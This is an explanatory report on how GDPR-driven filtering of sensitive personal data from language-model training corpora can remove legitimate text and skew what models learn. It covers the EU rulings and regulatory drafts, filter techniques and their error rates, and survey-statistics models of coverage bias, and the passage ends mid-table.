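# How filtering out sensitive categories of data changes what language models know and value

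## Sensitive personal data and the legal pressure to keep it out of training

A sensitive-category filter is any rule or classifier that keeps text out of a language model's training data because the text may reveal protected traits of individual people, such as their health, religion, political opinions or union membership. The main legal pressure to use such filters comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The regulation covers information about people, so it does not cover a general discussion of diabetes or trade unions. But filters operate on words, pages and whole websites, and a page that mentions one person's illness often explains the illness as well. Removing enough of those pages could leave a model knowing less about medicine, religion or politics, or give it an unbalanced picture of them. Most of the evidence on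 how far this happens is indirect.

### How a model learns from text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer splits a huge corpus, much of it text from the web, into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, the training procedure tries to lower the sum

−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

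which is small when the model gave a high probability to the words that in fact came next. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the sum. Nobody enters facts one by one. If many texts in the corpus explain how a strike ballot works, the model gets better at predicting such explanations, and its knowledge of strike ballots comes from that improvement. A text that a filter has removed adds no term to the sum, so the model can pick up its content only from other texts that carry the same information.

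This stage produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers train it further on much smaller sets of example conversations and on ratings of its answers, which turns it into an assistant and shapes what it will say or decline to say. Many products also have a guardrail, a separate model or rule that checks inputs or outputs while the system is in use. When a chatbot doesn't answer a question about a religion, it is therefore hard to tell whether the cause is thin pretraining data, cautious post-training, or a guardrail that blocked the answer.

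### The special categories

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of personal data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation. Lawyers call these the special categories. "Processing" includes merely collecting or storing the data. The prohibition has ten exceptions, including explicit consent and data that people have manifestly made public themselves.

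Lawmakers singled out these traits because exposure can seriously harm people. Employers have blacklisted union members, and governments have persecuted people for their faith, ethnicity or sexuality. According to the regulation's recitals, such data are particularly sensitive in relation to fundamental rights, and processing them can put those rights at significant risk.

These rules apply only to facts about individual people. The statement that a named nurse belongs to a union is special category data, but the GDPR does not restrict training on the statement that nurses' unions bargain over staffing levels, because that is not personal data. The regulation also does not protect the dead, so a biography of a sixteenth-century religious reformer can discuss his beliefs in detail without raising an Article 9 problem.

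Many texts contain both sensitive personal data and general knowledge. A news report may quote a named union organiser on why nurses went on strike. A forum post about living with HIV may contain both health information about its writer and practical knowledge that few textbooks offer. The people explaining the subject in these texts also have the sensitive trait, so a developer who deletes the whole page to remove the personal data also loses the explanation.

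### Two rulings of the Court of Justice

How much text falls under Article 9 depends on what it means to "reveal" a trait. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this broadly in August 2022, in a Lithuanian case (C-184/20). An anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission put parts of the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing the name counted as processing special category data, because a reader could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it. The judges noted that the regulation uses "revealing" for some traits and "concerning" for others, and declined to read "concerning" more narrowly.

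The consequences for a web corpus are large, because a parish newsletter that lists its volunteers, or a charity run's page thanking former patients, can let readers infer a sensitive trait of a named person without stating it. A year later, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority (C-252/21), the Court added that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless a derogation applies. Read strictly, that would cover almost any large scrape of the web.

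An older judgment offers developers some relief. In *GC and Others* (C-136/17, September 2019), four people had asked Google to stop showing certain links in searches for their names. One link led to an article about a man's role in the Church of Scientology, others to reports of a criminal conviction. The Court refused to exempt search engines from the prohibition on processing sensitive data, but held that it binds their operators only "within the framework of" their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". If the prohibition had applied in the ordinary way, Google would have had to vet every page before listing it. In practice, the duty arises when a search on someone's name brings up the page, and the operator checks the link after that person complains.

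### What the European regulators ask of developers

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has proposed applying this reasoning to AI. Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted on 7 July 2026, cover private companies that scrape the web for training data or reuse a dataset scraped by someone else. A company that sets out to collect special category data needs one of the derogations in Article 9 as well as an ordinary legal basis. Consent will rarely help, since scrapers have no contact with the people concerned. The board also concedes that developers often cannot tell until after scraping whether they have collected special category data, and that some will probably get through whatever they do.

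For that remainder the board considers *GC and Others* potentially relevant, on four conditions:

- The developer's processing resembles that of a search engine in the relevant respects.
- It involves special category data only incidentally and residually, with no intention to process them.
- It is difficult or impossible to assess whether, and how far, the data include special categories, and therefore to prevent their collection.
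- The developer takes measures, within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, to prevent the dissemination of such data.

"Incidental and residual" processing here means processing that the developer does not intend but that will occur to some extent despite preventive measures. A developer that runs no filter therefore cannot invoke the exception.

The measures cover the whole life of a model. Before collection, the developer defines precise criteria, filters out special category data and excludes categories of websites that "structurally contain" them. After collection, it deletes any that remain, immediately or as soon as it identifies them, and when a person makes a plausible request. While building the model, it tests for and guards against attacks that extract training data, and it installs output filters to keep the finished system from disclosing special category data to users.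 Once the system is running, the developer constantly monitors the outputs and must act at once if such data appear, for example by tightening the output filter or restricting certain prompts or functions. The EDPB adds that developers should in the longer term consider "unlearning", the deletion of specific data from a trained model, which is not easy with current techniques.

This is much more than the Court required of Google. A search engine operator acts on a complaint, whereas an AI developer would have to filter before anyone complains and keep checking afterwards. The board's reason for the difference is understandable, since removing a fact from a trained model is much harder than removing a link from search results. But the requirement shifts the burden to the start of the process, when the developer knows least about what each page contains.

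The distinction between information about a person and writing about a subject also starts to blur at the beginning. For data with a fixed format, such as telephone or social security numbers, the board recommends pattern-matching rules, which can remove the number and keep the rest of the page. A diagnosis or a faith has no fixed format, so a developer has to rely on vocabulary, a classifier or the identity of the website. In its list of possible safeguards, the board suggests leaving out websites that are "particularly intrusive due to the sensitivity of their subject matter". Because this criterion is based on topic, it could well exclude a patients' forum or an advice site for gay teenagers, including everything on the site that isn't about a particular person.

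The EDPB's terminology makes matters worse, because it could easily lead a cautious compliance team to use one blocklist for legally distinct kinds of data. In a footnote, the board separates special categories from "sensitive data" in a looser sense, such as financial and location information, which Article 9 does not cover. Criminal convictions fall under Article 10. Yet in the passage on preventing the collection of special category data, the board gives data about minors and "certain sensitive data" as examples of what the excluded websites might contain.

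The draft also requires regular checks on whether the measures work, by which the board means whether they prevent the collection and dissemination of special category data. It does not require measuring how much lawful, impersonal text the filters remove. Only filtering too little carries a legal risk, so a developer has an incentive to delete text when in doubt.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary on a legal blog, praises the board's draft for its candour about what developers cannot know and what models cannot unlearn, but complains that the requirements do not always take those limits into account. The complaint has some merit. A developer must show both that it can hardly tell whether the data are there and that its measures against them are effective. These requirements are compatible if "effective" means reducing the amount of sensitive data rather than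 removing all of it, but the board does not say how large a reduction would be enough. The American privacy organisation EPIC, by contrast, has urged the board to go further.

The EDPB took comments on its July draft until 30 October 2026, and as of early December that draft still appears to be the only version. *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, a commentary from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, predicts that the final text will keep the draft's overall structure, with small but possibly important changes.

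In June 2023, before Europe's regulators asked for this, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission issued a notice to OpenAI about data for machine learning. It told the company to try to keep "special care-required" personal information out of what it collected, to reduce any that remained soon after collection, and to delete or de-identify any it still found before the text became a training dataset. The order of steps is close to the EDPB's, but the protected traits differ. The Japanese category includes criminal records and the fact of having been the victim of a crime, and it does not list trade union membership. A filter built to the Japanese definition would therefore tend to remove writing about crime but would not target writing about unions.

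### The Digital Omnibus

The EDPB can only interpret the GDPR, and its reading rests on an analogy with search engines that a court might reject. The European Commission wants to settle the matter with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that it proposed in November 2025. The package would add an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. Developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting special category data and remove any they found in their datasets or models. If removal required disproportionate effort, they would instead have to prevent the data from being used to produce outputs or disclosed to third parties.

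The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its own position on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a report on a German AI news site, the Council would tolerate special category data in training sets only as a residue that nobody set out to gather. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, stop them from appearing in outputs or reaching others. The Council also declined to narrow the definition of personal data as the Commission had wanted, but it added rules on pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers) that KIberblick sees as partly reviving that idea.

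Most of the public dispute is about another clause, Article 88bis, which would confirm that developers may process personal data for AI on the basis of "legitimate interest". This basis doesn't require consent, but the company's interest must be weighed against the rights of the people concerned. Many developers already rely on it, though whether the law allows this is disputed. The harshest criticism came two days after the vote, in *AI* (2026), a statement from noyb, the Austrian privacy organisation that Max Schrems chairs. Schrems called the text "digital expropriation". On noyb's reading, the law would presume that an AI company's interest outweighs people's rights, even if they were never its customers and entered the data decades ago. It also argues that the safeguards the Council cites, such as the right to object, would apply anyway under existing law, and that the gains would go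 mainly to large American firms that already hold the data.

KIberblick argues that a genuine balancing test survives, because the test is part of the provision to which Article 88bis refers. If that is right, noyb's "automatically" overstates the change. noyb also counts Germany among the supporters of the text, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it with Austria and Estonia. German objections concerned trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment more than training data. Months earlier, the European digital rights network EDRi had gone further than noyb's criticism of a single article. Its *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from March, welcomed the first deletions in the Council but called for the rejection of the whole package.

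Supporters of looser rules argue mostly from cost and competitiveness. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, records the Commission's aim of simplifying the rules to make the EU more competitive and its assurance that it does not intend to weaken protection. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council presidency, promised lower compliance costs and more innovation. Neither argument has much to do with special category data in particular. A better argument follows from the EDPB's own concessions. If some of this data will get into any web corpus despite honest efforts to keep it out, a prohibition without an express exception puts every developer at legal risk, however careful. Some on the business side still dislike the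 Commission's drafting. White cites Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, who thinks the original AI provisions create more problems than they solve.

Parliament has yet to take a position, and Rudl expects one in February 2027. The three institutions can begin their final negotiations only then, too late for the end-2026 deadline that EU heads of government set in March. A joint draft report from the civil liberties and industry committees in June largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy rules, according to the campaign site behind GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In early October, Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training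 und Co* (2026) described the camps as still far apart.

Article 9 applies as it stands until the negotiators finish. Even if the looser side prevailed, developers would still have a reason to filter, because the Commission and the Council would both still require them to delete special category data once they find it.

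## How filters decide what to remove

To comply with Article 9, a developer has to turn the legal question of whether a text reveals something sensitive about a living person into a test that a computer can run on billions of pages. The techniques differ mainly in how much they delete at a time, from a whole website down to a single name. They all look for signals that tend to accompany sensitive personal data, so they can wrongly remove ordinary writing that contains the same signals. Most published measurements come from filters for pornography, hate speech and other harmful text. Privacy filters work in much the same way, but their error rates could well differ.

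### Website exclusion

The bluntest technique checks only a page's address against the developer's blocklist of websites. The crawler or a later cleaning script drops every page from a listed site without examining the text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found this method in the documentation of Falcon. Falcon's developers compiled their list of harmful sites semi-automatically.

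If a similar list for Article 9 included a patients' association because of its members' forum, the association's guide to living with Crohn's disease would be removed too. Blocking a union's website because some pages name members would also remove its strike reports and explanations of labour law. Newspapers also name sick people and union members, but few developers would block a national newspaper. Excluding whole websites therefore probably most affects organisations run by the people concerned.

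### Word blocklists

With a word blocklist, a script searches the text for listed terms and removes any sentence or page that contains one, regardless of how the term is used. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran a hate-speech lexicon over samples of the web, its five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white".

A keyword list for sensitive personal data would need words such as "diagnosed" and "baptised". But a guide for patients may use "diagnosed" repeatedly, and a history of the Reformation can hardly avoid "baptised". *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from harm filtering, where the keyword "self-harm" can cause a filter to flag a medical article on suicide prevention. If one match is enough to remove a page, length also matters, because a long, thorough explanation has more chances to contain a listed word than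 a short advertisement does.

### Why patterns find phone numbers but not illnesses

The pattern-matching rules that the EDPB recommends for telephone numbers work because the numbers have a fixed form. A British mobile number is 07 followed by nine digits, and a developer can write this as a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of character strings. The expression will find numbers the developer has never seen, because all British mobile numbers must have this form. It will also match the occasional part number that has the same form.

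Mentions of illnesses and beliefs follow no fixed pattern. "I've been on metformin since the spring" suggests that the writer has diabetes without naming the disease, while "metformin lowers blood sugar" names the same drug but reveals nothing about anyone. "He stopped eating pork before the wedding" may point to a religious conversion, though it contains no religious words. A filter that looks for listed words can therefore miss sensitive disclosures and remove harmless text, and a longer list fixes only part of the problem.

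In *Is Your Model Sensitive?*, Gambarelli, Gangemi and Tripodi (2022) make the same distinction. They write that software can identify names, addresses and telephone numbers directly, but that health status and social status can be harder to identify or infer, and that the same keyword can be sensitive in one sentence and harmless in another. They cite a detector for names, phone numbers and similar items that reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 99.15%. That score is weak evidence of how well a filter would find someone's religion.

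### Document classifiers

A document classifier is a small model that scores whole pages. Developers train it on pages that people or a larger model have labelled as sensitive or not. It then estimates the probability that each new page is sensitive, and the developers remove pages that score above a threshold. A higher threshold removes fewer pages by mistake but misses more sensitive ones.

A classifier sorts pages by how closely they resemble labelled examples in subject, vocabulary and phrasing. This allows it to use context that a word list ignores, but a report about harmful material often resembles the material itself. Mendu and colleagues tried to address this with a harm filter called HarmFormer. Besides "safe" and "toxic", it has a "topical" class for pages that discuss a harm without promoting it, such as clinical guidelines on eating disorders. They trained HarmFormer on about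 253,000 web pages labelled by a prompted language model.

On held-out pages, HarmFormer found 81% of the toxic pages, and 88% of the pages it labelled toxic were toxic (its precision). Precision was 92% for sexual content but 59% for hate and violence, and the classifier missed more than half of the pages in that category. Most of the false positives were "reporting" pages, which relay a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it. These errors came partly from the prompted model that supplied HarmFormer's labels, which made the same mistake.

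A filter for union membership would probably have the same trouble with strike reports, because they quote organisers and describe members' grievances, much like pages that members write about themselves. Adding a "topical" class for pages that discuss unions without revealing anyone's membership might help, but the developer would have to label many borderline cases to train the filter.

The choice of classifier also affects which text a filter removes. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared toxicity classifiers that developers have used on real corpora and found that one flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another had flagged. Two companies that report using a toxicity classifier may therefore be removing quite different text.

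### Names joined to traits

The law protects people rather than topics, so a filter can get closer to the legal test by looking for a person and a sensitive trait together. Named-entity recognition software marks the names of people, organisations and places. A second detector looks for sensitive traits, and the filter flags passages in which a trait appears to belong to a named person.

Researchers have built parts of such a system for other purposes. For *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), Pilán, Lison, Øvrelid and colleagues had annotators mark confidential attributes in cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The labels follow the GDPR's special categories but merge some of them. Union membership and political opinions share a label, for example, so a detector trained only on these labels could not separate the two. A language model can also sort the data. *The Algorithmic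 Self-Portrait* (2026) contains a prompt that has a model divide the information in a note into personal data, special category data (with the traits in Article 9 as examples) and non-personal information.

Both tasks are easier than filtering the web because they start from a known individual. Each court case has a person to protect, and the prompt specifies that the note is about a person. On a web page, the filter has to determine whether there is anyone to protect. "Dr Anna Weber explains who should be tested for hepatitis C" puts a name next to an illness, but the doctor may not have it. A church history attributes beliefs to hundreds of named people, who may have died centuries ago. A report on a strike may name the minister who wants to ban it. The filter can also miss people it should protect. A forum post that begins "I was diagnosed last year" may contain no name, but acquaintances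 could still recognise the writer.

Classifiers do well on single sentences. The best model that Gambarelli and colleagues tested could tell with 98.2% accuracy whether a sentence contained sensitive information, though accuracy fell to 77.6% when a model had to choose among 61 categories of personal data. But small error rates add up over a page. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1.8% of harmless sentences and deletes any page that contains a flagged sentence. If the errors are independent, a harmless page of 50 sentences survives with probability 0.982⁵⁰, or about 40%, so the filter deletes about 60% of such pages. Real errors would cluster on certain pages, so the filter would delete fewer, but a developer still can't judge a page filter by its accuracy on sentences.

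### Redaction of single spans

A developer can use the same detectors to remove a few words and keep the rest of the page. *Current State in Privacy-Preserving Text Preprocessing for Domain-Agnostic NLP* (Sinha, Saha and Saha, 2025) distinguishes two methods. Masking replaces a name or other identifying detail with a generic label. Pseudonymisation substitutes a realistic alternative, so John at Microsoft might become Mike at Apple.

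Redaction depends on the same signals, so it makes the same mistakes, but each mistake removes less text. If the filter masks a doctor's name in a patient guide, the medical advice remains. But masking names in a church history removes the information about who founded which movement, and masking organisations in a strike report hides which union stopped work at which company. Pseudonymisation could even introduce errors, because a randomly chosen substitute may be the name of a real union that had nothing to do with the strike.

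Sinha and colleagues found that methods which look up entities in a knowledge base tended to mask too much, making the text less useful. The experiments they reviewed used only English text, so performance in most of the EU's languages is uncertain.

### What false positives cost

An invented example shows how much depends on the error rate. Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 pages about trade unions, and 2,000 of them reveal a private person's membership. A filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the other 98,000. It removes

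0.90 × 2,000 + 0.20 × 98,000 = 1,800 + 19,600 = 21,400 pages.

Recall, the share of target pages that the filter caught, is 90%. Precision, the share of removed pages that belonged to the target, is 1,800 / 21,400, or 8.4%. The subject loses 21.4% of its text, which leaves a retention rate of 78.6%. Changing one error rate at a time gives the following results:

| Target pages caught | Other pages wrongly flagged | Pages removed | Precision | Text lost on the subject |
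|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 21,400 | 8.4% | 21.4% |
| 90% | 5% | 6,700 | 26.9% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 1% | 2,780 | 64.7% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 20% | 20,600 | 4.9% | 20.6% |
| 99% | 20% | 21,580 | 9.2% | 21.6% |

The number of pages lost depends almost entirely on how often the filter flags harmless pages, because there are 49 of them for every sensitive one. Flagging another 1% of the harmless pages removes 980 pages, while catching another 1% of the sensitive ones removes only 20. Even when the filter flags just 1% of harmless pages, more than a third of what it removes is harmless.

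A developer could easily overlook this. On a test set in which half the pages are sensitive, the original filter would have a precision of 82% with the same error rates. It would also do well in the checks that the EDPB's draft guidelines require, since those concern whether sensitive data get through. The 19,600 harmless pages would be the ones that most resemble members' disclosures, such as strike reports and guides to joining a union, rather than a random sample of writing about unions.

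### Google's submission to the German government

The false-positive problem also appears in industry lobbying. *GDPR & AI* is an unsigned paper in the German parliament's public register of lobbyists. Google Germany's entry in the register, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), shows that the company sent the paper to the Federal Ministry of Finance on 4 March 2025 and lists no other recipient.

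Google argues that filters have trouble telling fact from fiction, the living from the dead, and names from ordinary words. In one example it gives, a filter for "a certain identifier" also removed numerical coordinates that a model needed to understand geometry. On Article 9, it warns that removing all information that might refer to sensitive matters would make models less useful to Europeans and less accurate about minority groups.

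The coordinates example is plausible because many identifiers are just strings of digits. But Google names neither the filter nor the model and gives no error rate. Its warning about minorities concerns an extreme policy, removing every potential reference, and Google cites no experiment that measured the effect. The company also has an interest in the outcome, because it wants regulators to concentrate on safeguards in the finished application, such as output classifiers, which would spare it much of the work of cleaning training data.

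The paper also states that personal data typically make up only a small fraction of training data. If so, an imprecise filter would delete mostly harmless text, as in the union example, but a precise one would remove very little text overall. Google's argument therefore depends on the quality of the filters, which outsiders can't assess without error rates.

### What developers disclose

Developers rarely publish enough to work out such rates. Stranisci and Hardmeier sorted the harm filters in their 55 reports into eight types:

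- training only on established sources such as Wikipedia
- selecting web pages by a signal such as votes on Reddit
- keeping pages that resemble high-quality text
- toxicity classifiers
- word lists and other rules
- website blocklists
- human involvement in building the dataset
- an unspecified internal safety policy

The survey found no description of a harm filter for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. It also found that the developers of early models such as BERT did not filter for harm, that a later group published its methods and sometimes its data, and that most reports on recent models contain only generic descriptions. One exception is the Dolma corpus, which its makers released along with details of their filters. Because the survey concerns harm, a missing description doesn't mean that the developer leaves personal data in, but it does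 suggest that outsiders should not expect much detail about privacy filters either.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, partly so that people can exercise their data protection rights (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). Compliance is patchy. In August 2026, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reported that the published summaries were very hard to find.

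Published summaries of training data can contain little detail about filtering. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for its Gemma 4 model family mentions "safety filtering" and "quality filtering", and says the process may involve removing pornographic, violent or illegal child abuse material. It does not mention health, religion or any other special category, and it gives no removal or error rates. AI Accountability Lab's evaluation, *Gemma 4*, marks the summary down mainly for giving high-level information where the template asks for detail.

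Google was slightly more specific about the earlier Gemma 2 models. It filtered "certain personal information or other sensitive data" out of their pretraining text, but did not define either term. Another Google paper, on protecting AI training data, mentions systems for de-identification and anonymisation. QuillBot, which makes writing software, gives a little more detail on its help page *Does the training data include personal or sensitive information?* The company says it does not intentionally train on sensitive personal information, but that its large text datasets may contain some. It automatically pseudonymises "certain sensitive fields" before training and removes personal information that its annotators come across.

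The word "fields" suggests items with a recognisable format, which are easy to detect. Neither company describes a detector for beliefs, diagnoses or union membership, or explains what it does with pages that such a detector flags. In Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, researchers who audited the EU summaries complain that privacy watchdogs can't assess whether companies train AI on sensitive data. The same secrecy makes it hard to find out how much harmless writing the companies remove.

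## What survey statistics predicts about selective removal

If a filter removed pages about unions at random, the remaining pages would describe unions much as before. Selective removal, in which the deleted texts differ systematically from the kept texts on the same subject, can change how the corpus describes that subject. Survey statisticians call the equivalent problem coverage error, which is error in an estimate that arises because part of the population had no chance of being included in the data. Their formulas show how far a given filter would shift the balance of opinion in a corpus, though language models differ from surveys in ways that limit the comparison.

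### Households without a landline

For decades, American survey firms drew their samples by dialling random landline numbers. People without a landline could not be selected, however many numbers a firm dialled. Researchers long believed that their standard list of numbers missed only about 5% of telephone households, as *More on the Extent of Undercoverage in RDD Telephone Surveys* (2010) recounts, and they thought such a small gap was unlikely to distort their results. As people gave up their landlines, the share of adults in mobile-only households rose from 2.9% in early 2003 to 24.5% in late 2009, according to *Integrating a Multimode Design Into a National Random-Digit–Dialed Telephone Survey*.

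The resulting bias depends on two quantities: how many people the survey excludes, and how much they differ from the rest. Let W be the excluded share of the population, K the average among those the survey can reach and E the average among the excluded. The average for the whole population is then

(1 − W) × K + W × E.

Subtracting this from K gives the error that a researcher makes by using K alone:

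bias = W × (K − E).

In words, the bias of the retained average is the excluded share multiplied by the retained average minus the excluded average.

Health insurance illustrates the formula. According to *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities*, 40.6% of American households had only mobile phones in 2012, and 27.9% of that group lacked health insurance, compared with 15.1% of those with landlines. Leaving aside people with no phone, a landline survey would have been off by roughly 0.406 × (15.1 − 27.9), or −5.2 percentage points, and would have reported 15% uninsured when the true figure was about 20%. In 2004 and 2005 the gap between the groups was wider, at 16 points, but the bias was little more than one point because fewer than one household in ten was mobile-only.

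The same exclusion can distort one estimate and leave another almost unchanged. Eckman and Kreuter (2013), in *Undercoverage Rates and Undercoverage Bias in Traditional Housing Unit Listing*, sent field workers to list every home in areas where a national fertility survey had already held interviews. The new lists missed 13.6% of the homes on the earlier ones. Assuming the earlier lists were complete, leaving out the people in the missed homes made the proportion of Jewish respondents 22.4% too low in relative terms and the proportion in the lowest income brackets 12.1% too high. It changed the average number of sexual partners by only 0.5%. A filter could similarly leave a corpus's account of strike law intact while changing the balance of opinion about strikes.

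### The formula applied to a filter

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 texts about trade unions, and a sensitive-category filter removes 400 of them. Half of the 600 kept texts are favourable to unions, as are 70% of the removed ones. The original corpus therefore had 300 + 280 = 580 favourable texts, or 58%. The filtered corpus has 50%, and the formula gives the difference directly:

0.40 × (50 − 70) = −8 percentage points.

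These figures are invented, and a 40% loss is high. If the filter removed 21.4% of the texts, as in the earlier example of false positives, the same 20-point gap would produce a bias of −4.3 points. At a loss of 2.8%, the bias would be −0.6 points. A more precise filter therefore usually produces less bias, but the gap may not stay the same. With fewer mistakes, more of the removed texts are members' own accounts, so their average opinion could move further from that of the kept texts.

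The removed texts may be more favourable to unions, perhaps because members are more likely than journalists to disclose union membership. A member who describes how the union helped after an accident at work discloses membership, so the filter should remove the text. A press report on the economic damage from a rail strike may not reveal anyone's membership. If members tend to write more warmly about unions than journalists do, removing the disclosures also removes favourable opinion.

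The opposite is possible too. People often go online to complain, and a post complaining about a shop steward reveals union membership as clearly as one praising him. The formula applies in both cases, but finding the sign of the gap requires measuring it.

### Why more data does not help

A large corpus would not make up for the data lost to selective removal, and *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) explains precisely why. The paper starts from a question statisticians were asking about government records, which was whether a dataset covering a non-random 80% of a population is better than a small random sample.

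The answer comes from writing the same error in another form. For each text, let R be 1 if the filter keeps it and 0 if it doesn't, and let G be 1 if the text is favourable and 0 otherwise. The retained share f is the average of R. The average opinion among kept texts is the average of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the average of G over the whole corpus leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). The result is Meng's identity:

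error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between inclusion and opinion, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion across the full corpus. The identity holds exactly however the filter works.

In the union example, the filter keeps 300 of the 580 favourable texts (52%) and 300 of the 420 others (71%), which makes the correlation about −0.2. The second factor is √(0.4/0.6), or 0.82, and σ is √(0.58 × 0.42), or 0.49. The product of all three is −0.08, the same eight points as before.

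The number of texts appears nowhere in the identity. Only the retained share matters, so a developer who crawls a hundred times as much of the web and applies the same filter will make the same error. What does change is the margin of error that a standard formula reports:

| Union texts before filtering | Texts kept | Favourable among kept | Usual 95% margin | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
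| 1,000 | 600 | 50% | ±4 points | −8 points |
| 100,000 | 60,000 | 50% | ±0.4 points | −8 points |
| 10,000,000 | 6,000,000 | 50% | ±0.04 points | −8 points |

Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." He measures the loss with an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would have the same expected squared error. For a large population this is approximately f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ². In the union example it is 38, so 38 texts drawn at random from the unfiltered corpus would, on average, give about as accurate an estimate of its balance of opinion as all six million texts in the filtered corpus.

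Much weaker correlations also make estimates less accurate when the dataset covers only a small part of the population. Using a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

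A developer can still reduce the error by keeping a larger share of the texts on a subject or by weakening the correlation between removal and opinion. Halving that correlation quadruples the effective sample size. But the correlation can't be calculated from the kept texts alone, because R is 1 for all of them. Survey researchers rarely know anything about the people they missed, whereas a developer who runs a classifier over a finished crawl has the removed texts and could compare them with the rest. The developer doesn't have the texts from blocked websites that the crawler skipped.

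### Three surveys of Covid vaccination

The best-known demonstration of Meng's argument comes from the pandemic, when official vaccination records gave researchers a rare chance to check survey results against something close to the truth. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021), which Meng co-wrote, compared three surveys of American adults with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

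| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate of first-dose uptake, mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was by far the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The intervals around the Facebook estimates were too narrow to see on a graph and centred on the wrong value. In April 2021, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10.

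Axios-Ipsos was more accurate than the Facebook and Census Bureau surveys mainly because of how it recruited people, not because it was smaller. Two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that the researchers checked also missed the CDC figure. Facebook surveyed its own active users, and the Census Bureau contacted only households for which it had a mobile number or email address. Ipsos recruited by post and gave internet access and tablets to panel members who had none. These "offline" members made up only 1% of one March sample, or 21 people, but leaving them out raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point, further from the truth.

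*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the study, objected that Meng's framework does not account for survey errors other than sampling bias and can't determine whether a survey is suitable for other purposes, such as tracking trends. The objection is partly right, and Bradley and colleagues acknowledged that their correlation, which they calculated from the total error, also included effects such as question wording. But the two large surveys also got the trend wrong, because their errors grew from a few points in January to double digits in May.

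Bradley and colleagues point out that the correlation, and with it the error, can rise even if people's willingness to respond stays the same, because the correlation also depends on how the outcome relates to that willingness. In early 2021, eligibility largely determined who had the vaccine, but personal choice mattered more later. Likewise, the same filter could barely affect opinion on one subject and distort it on another, so testing it on texts about unions wouldn't show what it does to texts about religion.

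### Weighting

Survey researchers commonly correct an unbalanced sample by weighting. If too few men respond, each man's answer counts for more. A developer could do the same to a corpus by showing the model some texts more often than others. Whether this works depends on why the data are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, following a classification that Donald Rubin introduced in 1976.

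Data are missing completely at random if removal is unrelated to anything about the texts. They are "missing at random", a standard but confusing term, if removal depends only on traits that the analyst can observe. For example, a filter might remove members' accounts more often than press reports, but do so regardless of opinion within each group. Data are missing not at random if removal still depends on opinion after the analyst accounts for the observed traits.

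The union example fits both of the last two cases. Suppose the 1,000 texts consist of 450 accounts by members and 550 press reports, and the filter keeps 150 of the accounts and 450 of the reports:

| Case and type of text | Favourable among kept | Favourable among removed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing at random: members' accounts | 80% | 80% |
| Missing at random: press reports | 40% | 40% |
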